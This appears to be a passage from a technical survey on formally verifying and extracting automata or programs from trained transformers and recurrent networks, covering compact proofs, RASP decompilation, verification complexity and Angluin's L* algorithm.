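Suppose one entry of the vector should be +1 for odd and −1 for even, and the output depends only on its sign. If each pass halves the existing error and adds at most 0.1 of new error, an error of at most 0.2 stays at or below 0.2 after every pass, because 0.2/2 + 0.1 = 0.2. Proving this bound for every vector in the two regions would complete the induction. But if each pass makes the error 10% larger, an initial error of 0.01 grows to 0.45 after 40 passes and exceeds 1 after 49, when the sign can flip, so tests with up to 48 passes would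 show no mistakes.

Writing a token avoids this build-up of error because each step replaces the vector with one of two fixed symbols. Wang and colleagues' rescaling keeps the overall size of the vectors constant, which helps in practice but does not bound the error. A proof for a looped transformer would also have to hold for any number of positions, since every pass updates the whole input.

### A proof about a fixed stack of layers

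A fixed stack has no repeated step to use in a proof by induction, but researchers can still prove things about it if they understand how it works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, each with one single-head attention layer and no feed-forward part, to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. They then proved lower bounds on the trained models' accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs.

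The simplest proof runs the model on every input. It gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average over 151 trained models, and takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. To find a shorter proof, the researchers first worked out the algorithm the model uses. Attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by one, so the largest number gets most of the attention, and the head copies what it attends to.

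This structure reduces the number of cases to check. For example, the researchers prove that the model must be right on the input 20, 50, 31, 12 if it is right on a set of simpler inputs, such as 20, 50, 20, 12 and 31, 50, 31, 12. These simpler inputs have the same maximum and last number as the original and contain at most one other value. Checking only such inputs, and assuming the worst about the order of the numbers, takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than the full test, and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%.

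Still shorter proofs give weaker guarantees.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different values | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers as a group | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The guarantee falls because the account of the algorithm leaves out small irregularities in the weights. A proof has to cover the case where these combine in the worst possible way, even if they mostly cancel in practice. When Gross and colleagues simplified each weight matrix separately, the worst-case errors multiplied until the guarantee was worthless. They expect this to be a serious obstacle in larger networks, where errors can combine over more layers.

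*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a way to grade explanations of a network, since a more accurate explanation allows a tighter bound from a shorter proof. Unlike activation patching, the method gives guaranteed bounds, but each bound covers inputs of only one length. The researchers also trained models on other numbers of inputs, and each model needed its own calculation.

### Programs recovered from trained transformers

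A program can describe what a fixed stack of layers does at every input length. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for recovering such programs from small GPT-2-style models. The method first rewrites the network in a RASP-like language whose variables hold symbols and positions instead of unnamed vector entries. This translation is exact if a linear operation can replace each layer normalization, but the program's length grows exponentially with the network's depth. The method then removes every part that has little effect on the output and, where possible, replaces the remaining matrices with simple operations such as "attend to the previous position".

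Two models that find the most frequent symbol in a string were converted into programs. The one-layer model's program had 56 lines, and the four-layer model's had 16,201,616. Pruning reduced both to three lines, which count how often each symbol occurs and choose the symbol with the highest count.

Another recovered program lists the symbols that may come next at each position in a string of brackets nested at most four deep. It averages over all the tokens so far, including the start marker, to get the share of each kind. It allows an opening bracket if the opening share minus the closing share is less than four times the start marker's share, a closing bracket if the opening share is larger than the closing share, and the end of the string if the two are equal. After "((()", the shares are 1/5 for the start marker, 3/5 for opening brackets and 1/5 for closing ones. The difference between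 the bracket shares is 2/5, which is more than 0 and less than 4/5, so either bracket may come next, but the string may not end.

This is a general rule in a network that neither writes steps nor repeats layers. The method found short programs for models on all eight algorithmic tasks where some model generalized to longer inputs, and for 9 of 14 formal languages. It failed on all six tasks where the models did not generalize. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues see these failures as evidence that such models contain no short program, but they note that the method can miss an existing program, for example if the normalization layers cannot be made linear.

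A recovered program does not prove how the network behaves on every input. The researchers count a recovery as successful if the program matches the model's predictions at every relevant position on at least 90% of sampled inputs of length up to 150. The program and the model may differ on the other inputs and on any longer ones.

Once a program exists, software can check it directly. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, translate C-RASP programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control systems that already has powerful verification tools. Each C-RASP counter becomes a variable that the Lustre program updates at every symbol. To compare two programs, the tool runs both on the same stream of symbols and tries to prove that they always give the same answer at the end of the string. Each benchmark took at most five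 minutes, including the time to learn a program from examples. No method can succeed on every C-RASP program, because even whether a program accepts a trivial language is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers the question correctly in all cases.

Parity has no C-RASP program, so there is no such program to recover. Yang and colleagues point out that C-RASP contains no non-trivial finite groups, which also rules out S5 and A5. The best case for a fixed stack therefore covers tasks that a transformer can learn without extra sequential steps. For the tasks that motivate scratchpads and loops, training a fixed stack is not known to find a general rule.

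### How hard verification is in the worst case

Checking a model's safety often means determining whether any input leads to a certain behavior. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) uses this as the basic problem of formal verification. For a model that accepts or rejects strings, the emptiness problem is whether it accepts at least one string. The equivalence problem is whether two models accept exactly the same strings.

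Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, prove that both problems are EXPSPACE-complete for a certain type of transformer. EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory exponential in the size of the input, and its complete problems are the hardest in the class. Unlike the limits based on TC0 and NC1, this one does not rely on a conjecture, because it is proven that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve an EXPSPACE-complete problem.

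The shortest string that a small transformer accepts can be extremely long. Suppose it accepts only strings that count up in binary, such as 0000#0001#0010# and so on up to 1111#. At each #, the transformer attends to the previous # and checks that the number has gone up by one. Each number and its # form a block, so with four bits the shortest accepted string has 16 blocks. Bergsträßer and colleagues use the blocks as numbered cells on the tape of a simulated machine. The transformer can check how each cell changes from one step to the next by looking back to the last block with the same number.

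The simulated machine can then run a much larger counter, with 2ⁿ bits, while the transformer's size grows only polynomially in n. The shortest accepted string has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols, which is over four billion for n = 5 and a number with more than 300 digits for n = 10. Someone testing the transformer would see it reject every string they could try, and would wrongly conclude that it accepts none.

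The theorem covers unique-hard-attention transformers, in which each attention head reads only the highest-scoring position and breaks ties by taking the leftmost or rightmost one. The models have a fixed number of layers, write no intermediate steps, and get information about order only by restricting attention to earlier or later positions. The result still holds if every number has a constant number of bits. These models cannot compute parity because they recognize only languages at the aperiodic level or below.

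Ordinary transformers use softmax attention, which spreads weight over many positions. Bergsträßer and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Sälzer and colleagues that verification is undecidable for softmax transformers without position encodings if precision has no fixed limit. These are worst-case results. The hard instances contain huge counters, and nobody has shown that training produces anything like them. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for types of transformers that cannot contain such counters and may be easier to verify. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) finds only a few works on verifying transformers, and the two it names study robustness.

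For finite automata, by contrast, both problems take polynomial time. An algorithm can compare two automata by starting from their pair of starting states, following every symbol from each pair it reaches, and recording which pairs occur. If no pair combines an accepting state with a rejecting one, the automata agree on every string of any length. Two versions of the parity automaton have at most four pairs, and two versions of the S5 automaton have at most 14,400.

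Written steps do not necessarily make a transformer easy to verify. In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) prove that softmax transformers with a chain of thought can carry out any computation, even when limited to models that generalize to longer inputs. No algorithm can therefore decide in general whether any input makes such a model give a certain answer. Recurrence does not guarantee easy verification either, since the same question is undecidable in full generality for state-space models, a family of recurrent networks.

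A recurrent network with fixed precision is formally a finite automaton, but usually a very large one. For example, a hidden state with 64 entries of 16 bits each has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible values. The network is easy to verify only once someone has a small transition table and good reason to believe that the network follows it.

### Tallying transitions from written steps

The simplest way to extract a table is to collect scratchpads and record each previous state, input symbol and next state. For 1011, the states, including the start, are 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, which gives the following tally.

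| Previous state | Input symbol | Next state | Times seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The combination of state 0 and symbol 0 is missing, but any string that begins with 0 supplies it. Larger tables need more data, but the amount is still reasonable. By a standard estimate, random moves cover all 1,320 entries for S5 after about 10,000 steps, or 20 runs of 512 moves.

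The tally can also show that the written state is incomplete. In the earlier example of a walker on a ring of four places, a "reverse" instruction changes the direction of later advances. If a model writes only the walker's place, "advance" from place 2 sometimes leads to 3 and sometimes to 1. An even split between the two suggests that the model keeps the direction somewhere else, while a split of 998 to 2 looks more like occasional errors.

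The same method works for a looped transformer if one can decode its states, but not for a fixed stack of layers that outputs only an answer, because there are no steps to count.

### Angluin's L\* algorithm

An algorithm can also build a table from answers alone. In 1987 Dana Angluin published L\*, an algorithm that learns an automaton by asking a teacher two kinds of questions. A membership query asks whether the automaton accepts a given string. An equivalence query proposes a complete automaton and asks whether it is correct. If not, the teacher returns a counterexample, a string on which the proposal is wrong.

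Suppose the teacher accepts strings with an odd number of ones. L\* begins with the empty string and tries each possible next symbol.

| String | Accepted? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | No | First state |
| 0 | No | Same as the empty string |
| 1 | Yes | Second state |
| 10 | Yes | Same as 1 |
| 11 | No | Same as the empty string |

Every known state now has a successor for each symbol, so L\* proposes the two-state parity automaton after only five membership queries.

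The equivalence query is still essential, because an automaton that accepts a string when its number of ones leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 4 would give the same answers to all five queries. The two automata first differ on 111, which has an odd number of ones but a remainder of 3. Given 111 as a counterexample, L\* starts testing each string with an extra 1 at the end. This separates 11 from the empty string, because 111 is rejected and 1 is accepted.

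If the teacher is a neural network, membership queries are easy to answer by running the network. Equivalence queries are harder because nobody can compare a proposed table with the network on every string, and *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (2019) notes that they are the main difficulty in practice.

### Extraction from recurrent networks

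Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, answer equivalence queries approximately. They divide the space of the network's hidden states into regions and treat each region as one state of a second automaton. They explore this automaton in parallel with the one L\* has proposed. When the two automata disagree on a string, the network's own output on that string settles which is wrong. If the L\* automaton misclassified the string, the string is a counterexample. If the regions were too coarse, they split one and start again.

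They trained networks on randomly generated automata and limited each extraction to 30 seconds. In 36 of 54 runs, they recovered the exact automaton that had produced the training data. For automata with ten states and three symbols, the extracted tables agreed with the networks on about 99.9% of strings of 1,000 symbols.

The search also found mistakes that ordinary tests had missed. One network, trained to recognize simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. The search soon showed that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Extraction then ran out of time, and the last table it produced did little better than chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe what the network had learned.

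Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that the network may differ from both automata even when the two agree. But a recurrent network does compute each state from the previous state and one symbol, so the first premise of the induction holds by design, with a vector in place of a written state.

### Extraction from transformers

An ordinary transformer has no such transitions. It processes the whole string at once, so adding a symbol starts a new run instead of updating an old state. In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) therefore approximated the transformer with a model that has a continuous state and extracted an automaton from that model. They describe the resulting state transitions as a simulation, not a true picture of how the transformer works.

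Adriaensen and Maene (2024) consider the intermediate model unnecessary. In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, they applied Weiss and colleagues' method directly to the transformer's vectors just before the output. They argue that if a transformer recognizes a regular language, these vectors must distinguish the automaton's states, even though the network computes each vector from the entire string.

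They trained one-layer transformers on strings of 32 symbols. For tasks the models learned well, such as tracking a walker on a short line with walls, extraction recovered the correct table in every run. For parity, it recovered the correct table in two of three runs, but the models made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average. On the last ten positions of 100-symbol strings, the parity models were right 45.8% of the time, no better than guessing, and the extracted tables predicted the models' outputs no better than guessing either.

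The extracted table was thus a general rule that the model followed only on short inputs. The search for counterexamples starts with the shortest strings, and it ended before it reached the lengths at which the models failed. So finding a two-state table did not show that the model understood the rule.

Tallying scratchpads can mislead in the same way. A tally of what Anil and colleagues' models wrote for strings of up to 20 bits would have produced a perfect parity table. But on a longer string, anyone can compare the written states with the table and see at which step the model departs from it, whereas with an answer-only transformer they can see only that the answer is wrong.

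Some transformers have no small table to extract, even in theory. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that the smallest automaton equivalent to a transformer can be doubly exponentially larger than the transformer. Their counting transformer is an example because the shortest string it accepts is doubly exponentially long, and an automaton needs at least about as many states as its shortest accepted string has symbols.

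### Comparisons of the three designs

Nobody appears to have compared how easy it is to check or extract what a fixed stack, written steps and a loop learn. The closest experiment, by Wang and colleagues, compares their accuracy. The table gives the results for S5 questions about one box after training on up to 16 moves. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Model | 32 moves | 64 moves | 128 moves |
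|---|---|---|---|
| One pass through 24 layers | 19% | 20% | 17% |
| 48 separate layers | 39% | 14% | Not reported |
| Written states | 12% | 4% | 0% |
| Loop with a target for every pass | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |

On this evidence, the design with the most readable steps was among the worst at following the rule on longer problems. Someone checking the written states would have caught its mistakes, but that does not make it a better model. The loop was far more accurate, and its training makes the intermediate states readable. However, Wang and colleagues did not extract a table from it or prove that its next step is always correct.

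S5 is also a poor task for comparing how well people can extract rules, because a fixed stack has no known general rule for it. A task using brackets nested at most four deep would be fairer, since all three designs could in principle learn a general rule for it. Researchers could measure how much computation each model needs for the same guaranteed accuracy, and how far beyond the training lengths an extracted rule still predicts the model's behavior.
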